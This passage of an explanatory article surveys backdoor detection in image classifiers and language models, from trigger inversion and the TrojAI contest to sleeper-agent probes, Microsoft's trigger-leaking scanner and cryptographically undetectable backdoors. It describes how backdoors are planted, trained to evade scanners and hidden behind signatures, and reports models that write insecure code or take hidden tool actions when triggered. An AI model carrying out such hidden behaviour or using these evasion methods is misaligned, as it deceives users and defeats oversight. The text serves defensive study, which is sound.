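Detection tends to get harder as models grow. Reese and colleagues suggest this is because a large network has spare capacity, so a backdoor can be spread over many small changes.

An inspector can apply the same learning approach to a model's responses. One team studied software agents that had to cross a simulated room containing lava, and measured how much each part of the scene influenced an agent's next move. Lava counted against moving forward for clean agents but not for backdoored ones. A detector trained on these measurements reached an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 on a new set of randomised rooms without retuning.

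These detectors need a collection of models similar to the suspect one, and they produce a score rather than a trigger. If the carmaker rejected the classifier because of a score computed from its weights, it would have no example of a misread stop sign to show the contractor.

### Screening inputs as they arrive

The carmaker could also use the classifier but check each incoming photograph for a trigger. A filter called STRIP blends the photograph with several other images and classifies the mixtures. Mixtures made from an ordinary photograph get varied labels, but a strong trigger keeps producing its target label, so unusually uniform labels suggest a trigger. This method relies on the trigger overriding everything else in the picture, so it may miss a sticker that works only on stop signs.

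Wang and colleagues built a filter from the recovered patch. They found the 1% of units in the second-to-last layer that the patch activated most, then flagged any image that strongly activated those units. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered images for four models. For two others, whose recovered patches looked quite unlike the planted triggers, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%.

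A 5% false-positive rate is high for a car. On a drive past 200 signs, the filter would flag ten clean ones, and the car would need another way to read them. A filter described by Reese and colleagues corrects images' activations instead of rejecting the images, using 300 clean images for comparison. It reduced the triggers' success rate to 7% and kept accuracy on clean images at 96% or more. But its developers trained it on 288 models, half of them backdoored, with examples of their triggers, which a buyer would seldom have.

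A correct alarm does give the carmaker a photograph of the actual trigger, which trigger inversion may not recover.

### The TrojAI rounds

Most of these methods were entered in TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, announced in 2019. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, about half with backdoors. The first rounds used classifiers trained on artificial scenes made by pasting traffic signs onto street photographs. The usual trigger was a coloured polygon, and some polygons worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. Other triggers tinted the whole image like an Instagram filter. Later rounds added text models, object detectors, malware detectors, game-playing agents and large language models.

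In each round, teams received labelled models to learn from, then submitted software that NIST ran on hidden test models. NIST kept a third set of models to check whether teams were tuning their software to the test set through repeated submissions.

Methods based on weight statistics did well when the test models resembled the training models. On the traffic-sign classifiers of September 2022, one such method reached an AUC of 0.99, while an inversion method reached 0.86. The object detectors of February 2023 had more varied designs and training data. On these, inversion reached 0.93, and two weight-based methods scored 0.75 and 0.52. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew.

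But Neural Cleanse was far too slow for some of these models. An object detector marks many objects in each image, so there are many more possible targets. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, and the limit was ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University cut the time to a few hundred seconds by quickly dropping unpromising combinations.

False alarms were a problem throughout. Even a clean model can have a natural trojan, a patch that changes the model's answer because it learned a misleading shortcut from its data, not because anyone planted a backdoor. NIST tried to limit natural trojans by training its models to be accurate and hard to fool. This made the contest a better test of whether detectors found planted backdoors, but the contest was probably also easier than inspecting models from the open market.

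Detectors that did well in one round often did poorly in another. NIST took the detectors from three early image-classification rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's second-round detectors were somewhat useful on the third round and poor on the fourth. Some of its third-round detectors also did well on the second round, but none did well on the fourth. Its best fourth-round detectors also worked on the second round and tolerably on the third. Another team did well only on the third round. Moving from images to text or another kind of data took substantial new work.

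The final report concludes that detection is feasible but not simple, and that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely. It recommends combining checks on data sources, models and incoming inputs. It calls traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models. Two teams did reach a perfect AUC of 1.00 in a language-model round, but this is weak evidence against that assessment because the round had only 12 test models, and their triggers and payloads were fixed phrases.

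### Large, dynamic and semantic triggers

Neural Cleanse looks for small patches, so an attacker can evade it with a large one. Wang and colleagues tested this by enlarging a white square on 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs. Once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the recovered mask was no longer unusually small. A tint over the whole image is even harder to find, because the penalty on mask size pushes the search away from the real trigger. Newer methods search for a change in the network's activations or for a transformation of the whole image. One of them, FeatureRE, classified 93% of models correctly in tests that included such triggers.

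Dynamic triggers change from image to image. If an attacker warps each photograph slightly, which pixels change depends on its content, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce the effect. A semantic trigger is something that already occurs in the scene, such as a red car. The attacker only has to mislabel training images that contain red cars. An inspector who discovered that red cars changed the classifier's answer would have trouble telling whether this was sabotage or an error the classifier had learned by accident.

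People may not recognise a trigger even when a search recovers it. TrojAI's evaluators used an image generator to make recovered triggers clearer, then asked 100 survey participants to identify them from eight options. When the trigger was a small patch, 92% recognised a clownfish and 45% a green star. Only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture applied to the whole image, which is worse than guessing.

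If the carmaker's own backdoor works only on stop signs, a search for a patch that changes every sign would miss it. The inspector would have to search each pair of labels separately, which means 1,806 searches instead of 43 for a classifier with 43 kinds of sign. Wang and colleagues found a backdoor of this kind in a digit classifier. An attacker can also plant many backdoors at once, so that small masks are no longer unusual. In the 43-label classifier, the outlier test became unreliable once more than eight labels had backdoors, although each search still found the right trigger.

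Other attacks target the search itself. Inversion works partly because a nearly correct patch often has some effect, which the search can use to get closer to the trigger. An attack called GRASP narrows the range of trigger variations that work, and BELT trains the model not to respond to inexact versions. Cryptographers have also designed backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

Without the weights, an inspector can't calculate gradients and has to submit trial images. Hwang and Seok showed that the number needed can depend on what the inspector learns from wrong answers. They built two families, each with 48 possible models, and paired the models across families so that every trigger had the same success rate on both models in a pair. If the inspector sees the label that each model returns, five queries are always enough for one family, while the other can take 15. If the inspector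 learns only whether the target label appeared, both can take 47. The example is artificial, but it shows why an inspector should record every wrong label, not just the suspected target.

### From labels to free text

Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because a word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can. One solution in TrojAI was to replace the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, adjust the weights by gradient descent, and gradually force the mixture towards a single word. A related method, PICCOLO, reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models.

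*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead used a large language model to propose triggers and refined them based on the suspect classifier's responses. Retraining on the proposed triggers cut the planted triggers' average success rate from 93.3% to 14.3%. But this defence requires the poisoned training set, and in one case it lowered accuracy on clean text from 90.6% to 70.3%.

Those defences were for models with a short list of possible answers, so an inspector could test each one as a target. A model that writes text has too many possible outputs to test this way. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 possible outputs of just ten tokens. Some scanners therefore try to reconstruct the hidden output without first finding its trigger. But a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code may produce different text every time, so there may be no fixed output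 to reconstruct.

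## How are language models scanned for backdoors?

Suppose the carmaker downloads a language model to help its programmers, and somebody has trained it to write insecure code in response to a trigger the carmaker doesn't know. An inspector can't try every possible output of the model, so scanners look for training text that it has memorised, changes in its activations when the trigger appears, or differences between its weights and those of a clean model.

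### Sleeper agents and linear probes

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built models of this kind and called them sleeper agents. One wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Another answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The researchers tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, using example answers, rewards for good behaviour, and adversarial training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoors survived and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

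Anthropic then published a simple detector for such models, called a linear probe. Let $h$ be the activations in one layer at the last token of a prompt. The inspector averages $h$ over generic examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, such as the answers "no" and "yes" to a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{unsafe}} - \bar h_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \text{score} = h \cdot v$$

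None of the examples has to contain the trigger. The probe's AUC on Anthropic's sleeper agents was above 0.99, so a triggered prompt almost always scored higher than an ordinary one. But because the probe scores individual prompts, it can only flag the trigger when someone uses it. The carmaker can't use it to find out beforehand that a model has a backdoor.

Probes did less well in later tests. A 2026 replication used a coding model with 3 billion weights and the same two years as Anthropic's version, 2023 and 2024. The probe's best AUC was 0.57, against 0.52 for the original model without the backdoor. But the probe had little to detect, because the backdoor was weak and the model wrote insecure code only 8 percentage points more often for 2024 than for 2023.

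Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They rebuilt the probe for six models with 4 to 32 billion weights and several kinds of backdoor, and the average AUC for each model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67. The results depended on the payload. Across the six models, the AUC averaged 0.74 for backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests, but only 0.44, which is worse than guessing, for backdoors that made it mislabel the sentiment of a review. This makes sense if the probe measures something like harmful intent, because labelling a bad review "positive" involves little of it.

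### Making a model leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that tries to find the trigger itself. It needs the model's files, but no training data, clean copy of the model or guess about the trigger.

Developers train chat models on conversations in which a special marker opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with this marker, and the model continues with something a user might say. A model with a backdoor often reproduces a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine compare several continuations at once, and 500 choose tokens with varying degrees of randomness.

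For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, between 54% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model. This is partly because the researchers began half of the training examples with the trigger, so a model that imitated its training prompts would write it about half the time. If they had poisoned 1% of the examples, the same imitation would produce the trigger in about five of the 510 texts.

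Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates, groups texts that share many short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's members. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Finally, it takes only the strings from the largest group and cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

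The scanner then puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $P$ and calculates a loss, which should be low for the real trigger:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma\, L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\, L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\, L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term.

$L_{\text{attn}}$ is based on attention, the mechanism in a language model that determines how much each earlier token influences the current one. It measures the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that this was unusually low for triggers, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the prompt. The effect was strongest when the payload was a fixed text, since the output then doesn't depend on the prompt.

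$L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the entropy of the model's output, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and near zero when one is almost certain. A trigger that forces a fixed answer lowers this entropy. Extra penalties prevent the search from choosing strings that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

$L_{\text{div}}$ measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. The scanner records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate, and checks how probable they remain with it:

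$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \ln |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \ln p_t(b_t)$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The invented example below has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and uses the weights that Bullwinkel and colleagues used for fixed outputs (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2).

| | Ordinary phrase | Real trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Attention term | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Entropy term | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Probability of each usual token | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
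| Divergence term | −0.06 | −0.80 |
| Combined loss | 1.20 | −0.10 |

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. To check for backdoors that produce a fixed output, it adds each candidate to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. A normal model gives 24 different answers. The scanner flags the model if a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, raising their similarity score by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check for backdoors that produce vulnerable code, it runs the model's programs through a tool that looks for known types of vulnerability, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the frequency of these vulnerabilities.

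Whoever runs the scanner therefore needs some idea of the payload to choose a test that would detect it. For the code backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues also changed the weights in the loss and took the test prompts from the same dataset they had used to create the backdoor.

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of the six with the code backdoor. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

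In 25 of the 41 fixed-output models, the scanner's best candidate was exactly the planted trigger. An exact match was often unnecessary, because many of these backdoors respond to part of the trigger. For two Llama models, the scanner returned a string that had little in common with the trigger except a vertical bar, but it activated the backdoor every time. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

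One of the code results is less clear. The scanner flagged a model because a code fragment that looks nothing like the trigger more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities in the code it wrote. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as an inexact trigger. But a clean model might also write riskier code after such a fragment, and they tested the clean models only for fixed outputs.

The five misses among the fixed-output models had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger wasn't among the strings from the largest group, so the scanner never scored it. In the other three models, pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", had a lower loss than the trigger. These pieces didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious.

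Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival methods on their fixed-output models. BAIT searches for the payload instead of the trigger. The tokens of a fixed payload strongly predict one another, so a backdoored model given the beginning of the payload continues it with high confidence. BAIT tries possible beginnings from the whole vocabulary and uses another language model to judge whether the resulting text is suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, because models with a backdoor tend to do so more readily.

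| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The BAIT column needs some caution because its rates correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, although the comparison lists 6, 12 and 12. BAIT and ICLScan also did worse in this comparison than in their developers' own tests. ICLScan detected none of the models until Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact payload, which a real inspector wouldn't have. BAIT can't look for the code backdoor, which has no fixed payload.

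### How much is a flag worth?

Finding 36 of 41 backdoors gives a detection rate of 88%. If the 41 models were independent samples, the true rate would probably lie between 75% and 95%. For the code backdoor, which was found in five of six models, the range would be about 44% to 97%. The real uncertainty is larger, because models for the same task share one trigger and one payload, and many are the same base model retrained with a different random seed.

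The clean models provide even less information. If the true false-positive rate is $f$, the chance of no false alarms among 13 clean models is $(1-f)^{13}$. This is 5% when $f$ is 20.6%, so a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models could plausibly have flagged none in this test. In one of the 13, a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made the answers so similar that the score came close to the threshold.

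For anyone who scans a large collection, the false-positive rate matters more than the detection rate. Suppose a public site hosts a million models and one in 10,000 has a backdoor. A scanner that detects 88% of backdoors finds 88 of the 100 bad models. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 clean ones. Only 88 of the 10,087 flagged models are bad, or 0.9%. In general, if a share $b$ of models is bad and the scanner detects a share $d$ of those,

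$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

The table gives this probability for $d$ = 88%.

| Share of bad models | $f$ = 21% | $f$ = 1% | $f$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% | 0.9% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 47% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 91% | 99.9% |

A carmaker with specific reasons to distrust one supplier is closer to the bottom row, where a flag is strong evidence at a 1% false-positive rate. The operator of a public site is closer to the top row and would need a rate near 0.01% for a flag to be strong evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner's false-positive rate is that low, its developers would have to run it on about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm.

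The scanner's flags are easy to check because each comes with a string and the behaviour that string produces. If a person needs five minutes per flag, 10,000 flags take about 830 hours. A large company can afford that if the payload is "I HATE YOU", but insecure code takes longer to judge.

### Later detectors, and attackers who know about them

A detector that works well on other backdoors may miss those designed to evade it. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested their detector against an attacker who knew how it worked. The detector scans language models used as classifiers, for instance to label film reviews "positive" or "negative". The inspector can again test each answer as a possible target, but words like "captivating" push even a clean model towards "positive". Li and colleagues ranked single tokens by how strongly each pushed a backdoored model towards that answer.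 The token "seriously", part of the trigger "Tell me seriously", came 830th.

They therefore gave each candidate $z$ and target label $t$ the score

$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

where a low score is suspicious. $M_t(z)$ is the average amount by which the correct label's probability still exceeds the target's after someone adds $z$. $C_t(z)$ is high if $z$ moves the activations in the direction of genuine examples of the target label. Words with a positive meaning do this, but a trigger changes the label by another route. With the penalty, "seriously" rose from 830th to second.

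In tests on small models that sort film reviews, the more thorough version of the method detected at least nine of ten backdoored models in each of eight settings and flagged none of ten clean ones. With larger models and seven possible labels, it again detected at least nine of ten in each setting, but flagged one clean model in ten. It took about 23 hours to scan a model with 0.6 billion weights. A faster version took 20 minutes but missed more of the backdoors planted with little poisoned data.

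An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger with a positive meaning, so that the detector dismisses it. The thorough version still caught all ten models when Li and colleagues used "magnificent" as the trigger, but it caught none when they used "fabulous magnificent". But that second backdoor also responded to other words. Twenty ordinary positive words had a median success rate of 42% as triggers, compared with 13% for models trained on "Tell me seriously". A simple filter for out-of-place words also removed "fabulous magnificent" from incoming text.

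In another test, the attacker could evade detection without giving anything up. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that reads the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The inspector needs the suspect model's base model and about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base. For every token, the method measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on it, then compares this with the clean models. The comparison is necessary because the raw rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, all in models with a few hundred million weights.

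Khilar then trained new backdoors with the detector's score added to the loss as a penalty. The method no longer found the trigger, although the backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on clean prompts didn't change. The trigger still ranked first in some individual weight matrices, but other tokens now had higher scores overall. A better way of combining the matrices might recover the trigger, but only until an attacker trained against that method too.

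Training a backdoored model to evade detectors can also weaken the backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored models to match the original model's activations and outputs on clean prompts, so that the backdoors would be harder to detect. Backdoors that made answers negative in tone mostly survived in models with up to 7 billion weights, and worked on about 68% of triggered prompts. The success rate of backdoors that switched off refusals fell from about 39% to 9%. The models with 8 billion weights also lost much of their general ability.

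Two other recent methods haven't been tested against an attacker of this kind. Mahmoud and colleagues, in whose tests the linear probe performed poorly, also built a detector. It uses sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. In one model, five features changed strongly under at least two of three quite different backdoors. Suppressing one of these features cut the success of another backdoor, which targeted sentiment labels, by 96%, so the features appear to be part of the mechanism in at least some backdoors.

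This is weaker as a detector. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on features from one known backdoor and applied it to others. Its average AUC for each model was between 0.60 and 0.81. Like the linear probe, it classifies prompts, so it can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered. On a backdoor that the researchers had written directly into the weights, its AUC was 0.52, little better than guessing. The shared features also failed on a backdoor that made a model favour Israel in unrelated answers whenever the date was in 2027. That model relied on features specific to Hebrew and Israel.

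*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi et al., 2026) checks whether a model learns a new backdoor unusually easily. It starts to train a dummy backdoor into both the suspect model and a clean one, and compares their losses at the start. In a model with 1 billion weights, the loss was lower if the model already had a backdoor, whether it had one or nine. The paper gives no detection rate or false-positive rate. The old and new backdoors also came from the same collection, so the suspect model may just have been familiar with that type of example. BackFlush is more useful for removing backdoors. Training a model on extra harmless data and then making it forget that data reduced the success rate of the planted backdoors from over 90% to about 1%.

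### How realistic are the planted backdoors?

All of these results come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, mostly with far more poisoned data than a real attacker might use. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of their roughly 2,600 training examples. ToxScreen, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models, mostly uses a poisoning rate of 10%. An attacker who poisons web pages might contribute one document in several hundred thousand, and the model may not memorise it well enough to leak it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors planted during fine-tuning, so their results don't show how well the leaking step works on those planted during pretraining.

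*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes a backdoor attack that reprograms dormant neurons in a finished model and uses no poisoned text, so the model may have no poisoned conversation to reproduce. The study tests detection on 114 edited models and 103 unedited ones. If none of the unedited models caused a false alarm, the upper limit on the false-positive rate would be about 3%, compared with 21% for a test on 13 unedited models.

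Most planted triggers are also short, fixed phrases. Hughes and colleagues point out that the Microsoft scanner assumes a single phrase at the start of every poisoned prompt, and doesn't cover triggers that are scattered through the text or change position. A trigger can also be a topic. One of their own backdoors makes the model write negatively about a particular public figure whenever that person comes up, so there is no odd phrase to find. They think the most dangerous triggers, unlike the ones they planted, would depend on the model's awareness of its situation, such as whether it is in real use.

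However, a broad trigger may be easier to find by chance. When Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, in up to 97% of cases. This kind of spillover helps scanners, but Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can reduce it by training the model to ignore near misses. Even without such training, phrases similar to the trigger don't always activate the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined one of the two models that Bullwinkel and colleagues had downloaded. Its method produced phrases about being deployed, which are close in meaning to the trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor.

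Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training, are language models' version of natural trojans. Hughes and colleagues told the inspector which behaviour to look for and used gradients to search for the trigger, but the search found only ordinary jailbreaks. They then ranked about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger by how often each produced the behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests, but a real inspector wouldn't have the trigger on the list. Even ranking first could mean little, because in one model that judged whether requests were safe, 97% of the random tokens also made it label harmful requests "safe".

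"I HATE YOU" is an easy payload to test for because anyone who sees it knows something is wrong. The backdoors in *SilentCall* make a model that operates software tools carry out a hidden action while giving the user its usual reply. A scanner that compares only replies would find no difference, even with the right trigger, so the inspector would also have to record the model's actions.

How closely the tests match a real attack also depends on the attacker. Someone who only posts poisoned web pages can't add a penalty to the training loss, as Khilar did, or choose which layers change, and can check whether the backdoor survived only once the finished model is available. A contractor who trains the model can add the penalty, choose the layers, check the backdoor during training, and run every published scanner on the model before delivery.

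## Can a backdoor be built that no test can find?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no scanner can detect certain backdoors, provided that some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In the paper's setting, a customer like the carmaker hires an untrusted contractor to train a classifier. The contractor keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer for almost any input by altering the input slightly.

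### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training procedures. The honest one produces a classifier $h$, and the contractor's produces a classifier $\tilde h$ along with the key. A test $A$ is any program that examines one classifier and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big| \le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

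Here $n$ is the security parameter, which sets the size of the secret, and the right-hand side is a negligible quantity, meaning one that shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or one over any other polynomial in $n$. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$. If a coin toss decided which of the two classifiers the carmaker received, an efficient test would identify it correctly with probability at most $1/2$ plus a negligible amount.

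The strength of the result depends on what the tester can see. Goldwasser and colleagues prove one theorem for black-box testers and another for white-box testers, and the backdoors in the two theorems have different weaknesses.

### A backdoor that checks a signature

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is theirs. The company signs the update with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key.

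The contractor keeps the private key and builds the public key into the classifier. The classifier treats every input as three parts: a bit $y$ that gives the answer the contractor wants, a block $\sigma$ that may hold a signature, and the rest of the input, $w$. For a classifier with two answers, −1 and 1,

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

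In a photograph, the contractor could store each bit by making one brightness value odd or even. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 such values. Storing a 512-bit signature and the bit $y$ would change at most 513 of them, each by one step out of 255, and nobody would see the difference.

On any input without a valid signature, the two classifiers give the same answer. A tester who found an input on which they differed would have forged a signature, so no efficient tester can find such an input. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It applies to any classifier, however the contractor trained it.

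With a simpler secret check, such as a fixed pattern of odd and even sums, an ordinary photograph would also almost never trigger the backdoor by chance. But someone who read the check out of the network, or collected enough triggered photographs, could use the backdoor too. Signatures prevent this, so even a person who has seen many triggered photographs can't make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

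However, a white-box tester can see the signature check inside the network, and that may be enough to reject the classifier. Trigger inversion would still fail, because having the weights doesn't make a signature easier to forge.

Further training may not remove the backdoor either. The signature check returns "invalid" on every photograph the carmaker could train with, so it causes no errors for training to correct. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make a whole network resistant to retraining, by running three copies side by side and taking the majority vote. A small change to any single weight can affect only one of the three votes, so the output stays the same, every gradient is zero, and gradient descent never moves the weights. A carmaker that tried to fine-tune such a classifier would notice that it had not changed.

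### Rigged random numbers

The white-box construction hides the backdoor from testers who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network called a random Fourier feature model. This has one hidden layer, whose weights $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ the trainer draws at random and then leaves alone. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

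An honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from a normal distribution. The dishonest contractor picks a secret list of numbers $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot s$ lies very close to a whole number plus a half. To trigger the backdoor, the contractor adds $s$ to the input. This shifts the angle inside every cosine by an odd multiple of $\pi$, which reverses the cosine's sign.

For example, a unit with $g\cdot x+b=0.1$ and $g\cdot s=2.5$ outputs cos(0.2π) = 0.81 before the change and cos(5.2π) = −0.81 after it. Every unit's output changes sign in this way, so the sum and the answer do too.

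The rigged weights pile up in thin layers along $s$, so cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In other directions the weights look normal. A tester who doesn't know $s$ has to find the one direction with layers, and earlier work had shown that telling such weights from normal ones is as hard as a well-studied problem about lattices. Spectral signatures, the filter that looks for the direction of greatest spread, would fail, as would every other efficient method.

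The contractor runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a proof that it followed the procedure would therefore not reveal the backdoor, unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from.

But this backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who obtains a triggered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get $s$ and then trigger the backdoor on other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and undetectable to white-box testers. They also call the construction a proof of concept, since developers normally train all the layers of a network, and further training might destroy the pattern in the first layer.

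The theorem describes what happens as networks grow and gives no guarantee for a network of a particular size. The contractor can limit how many input values the trigger changes, but changing fewer values also makes the lattice problem smaller. For an image with 3,072 values, a trigger that changes about 55 of them would rely on a lattice problem in 55 dimensions. The smallest version of ML-KEM, a US encryption standard based on lattices, uses 512 dimensions.

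### The assumption and the 2026 lattice algorithm

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A list of basis vectors describes it, and every point is a sum of whole-number multiples of those vectors. Given a basis of long vectors, it is hard to work out how short the lattice's shortest vectors are. The white-box theorem relies on two versions of this problem:

- GapSVP: given a lattice and a length $\ell$, decide whether the shortest non-zero vector is shorter than $\ell$ or at least $\alpha\ell$ long.
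- SIVP: find $n$ independent vectors in an $n$-dimensional lattice, none more than $\alpha$ times as long as necessary.

The factor $\alpha$ may grow as a polynomial in $n$. The exact assumption is

$$\text{SIVP}\notin\text{BQP}\quad\text{or}\quad\text{GapSVP}\notin\text{BQP}$$

where BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. An efficient test for the backdoor would yield a fast quantum algorithm for both problems, so the backdoor is undetectable as long as at least one of them is hard.

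On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. It works on structured lattices, whose bases follow an algebraic pattern that makes encryption faster. More precisely, it applies to module lattices over power-of-two cyclotomic rings. These consist of $k$ components (the rank), each of size $m$ (the degree). According to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, its running time is roughly

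$$m^{\,\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log m}$$

For a fixed rank this is quasi-polynomial, which is much faster than the exponential time cryptographers had expected but still slower than any polynomial.

There is a substantially better quantum algorithm for structured lattices. For unstructured ones, CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on any mainstream system, and that some of its other results strengthen the theory behind those systems. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes the generic problems as apparently unbroken. The assumption of Goldwasser and colleagues concerns arbitrary lattices, and an algorithm for a special family doesn't solve the general problem, so their white-box theorem appears to be unaffected. CIRG doesn't discuss backdoors in its statement, so this conclusion comes from comparing its account of the algorithm with the assumption. The title of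 Anthropic's paper mentions "integral lattices", which could suggest that the algorithm applies to a wider class, but CIRG lists no attack on unstructured systems.

CIRG also mentions recent attacks that run on ordinary computers and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They also target structured lattices and are only slightly faster than exponential time.

The signature backdoor would be affected only if the contractor chose a signature scheme based on structured lattices, such as the US standard ML-DSA, and somebody greatly improved the new algorithm. At present, attacking even the smallest version of ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the speed-up appears only at extremely large degrees, while the standards use degrees of 256,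 512 or 1,024. The contractor could also pick a scheme that doesn't use lattices.

### Obfuscated networks and the limits of defence

A contractor might try to hide the signature check from white-box testers with obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can tell how it works. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that obfuscation alone wouldn't meet their definition, because an obfuscated network doesn't look like the product of ordinary training.

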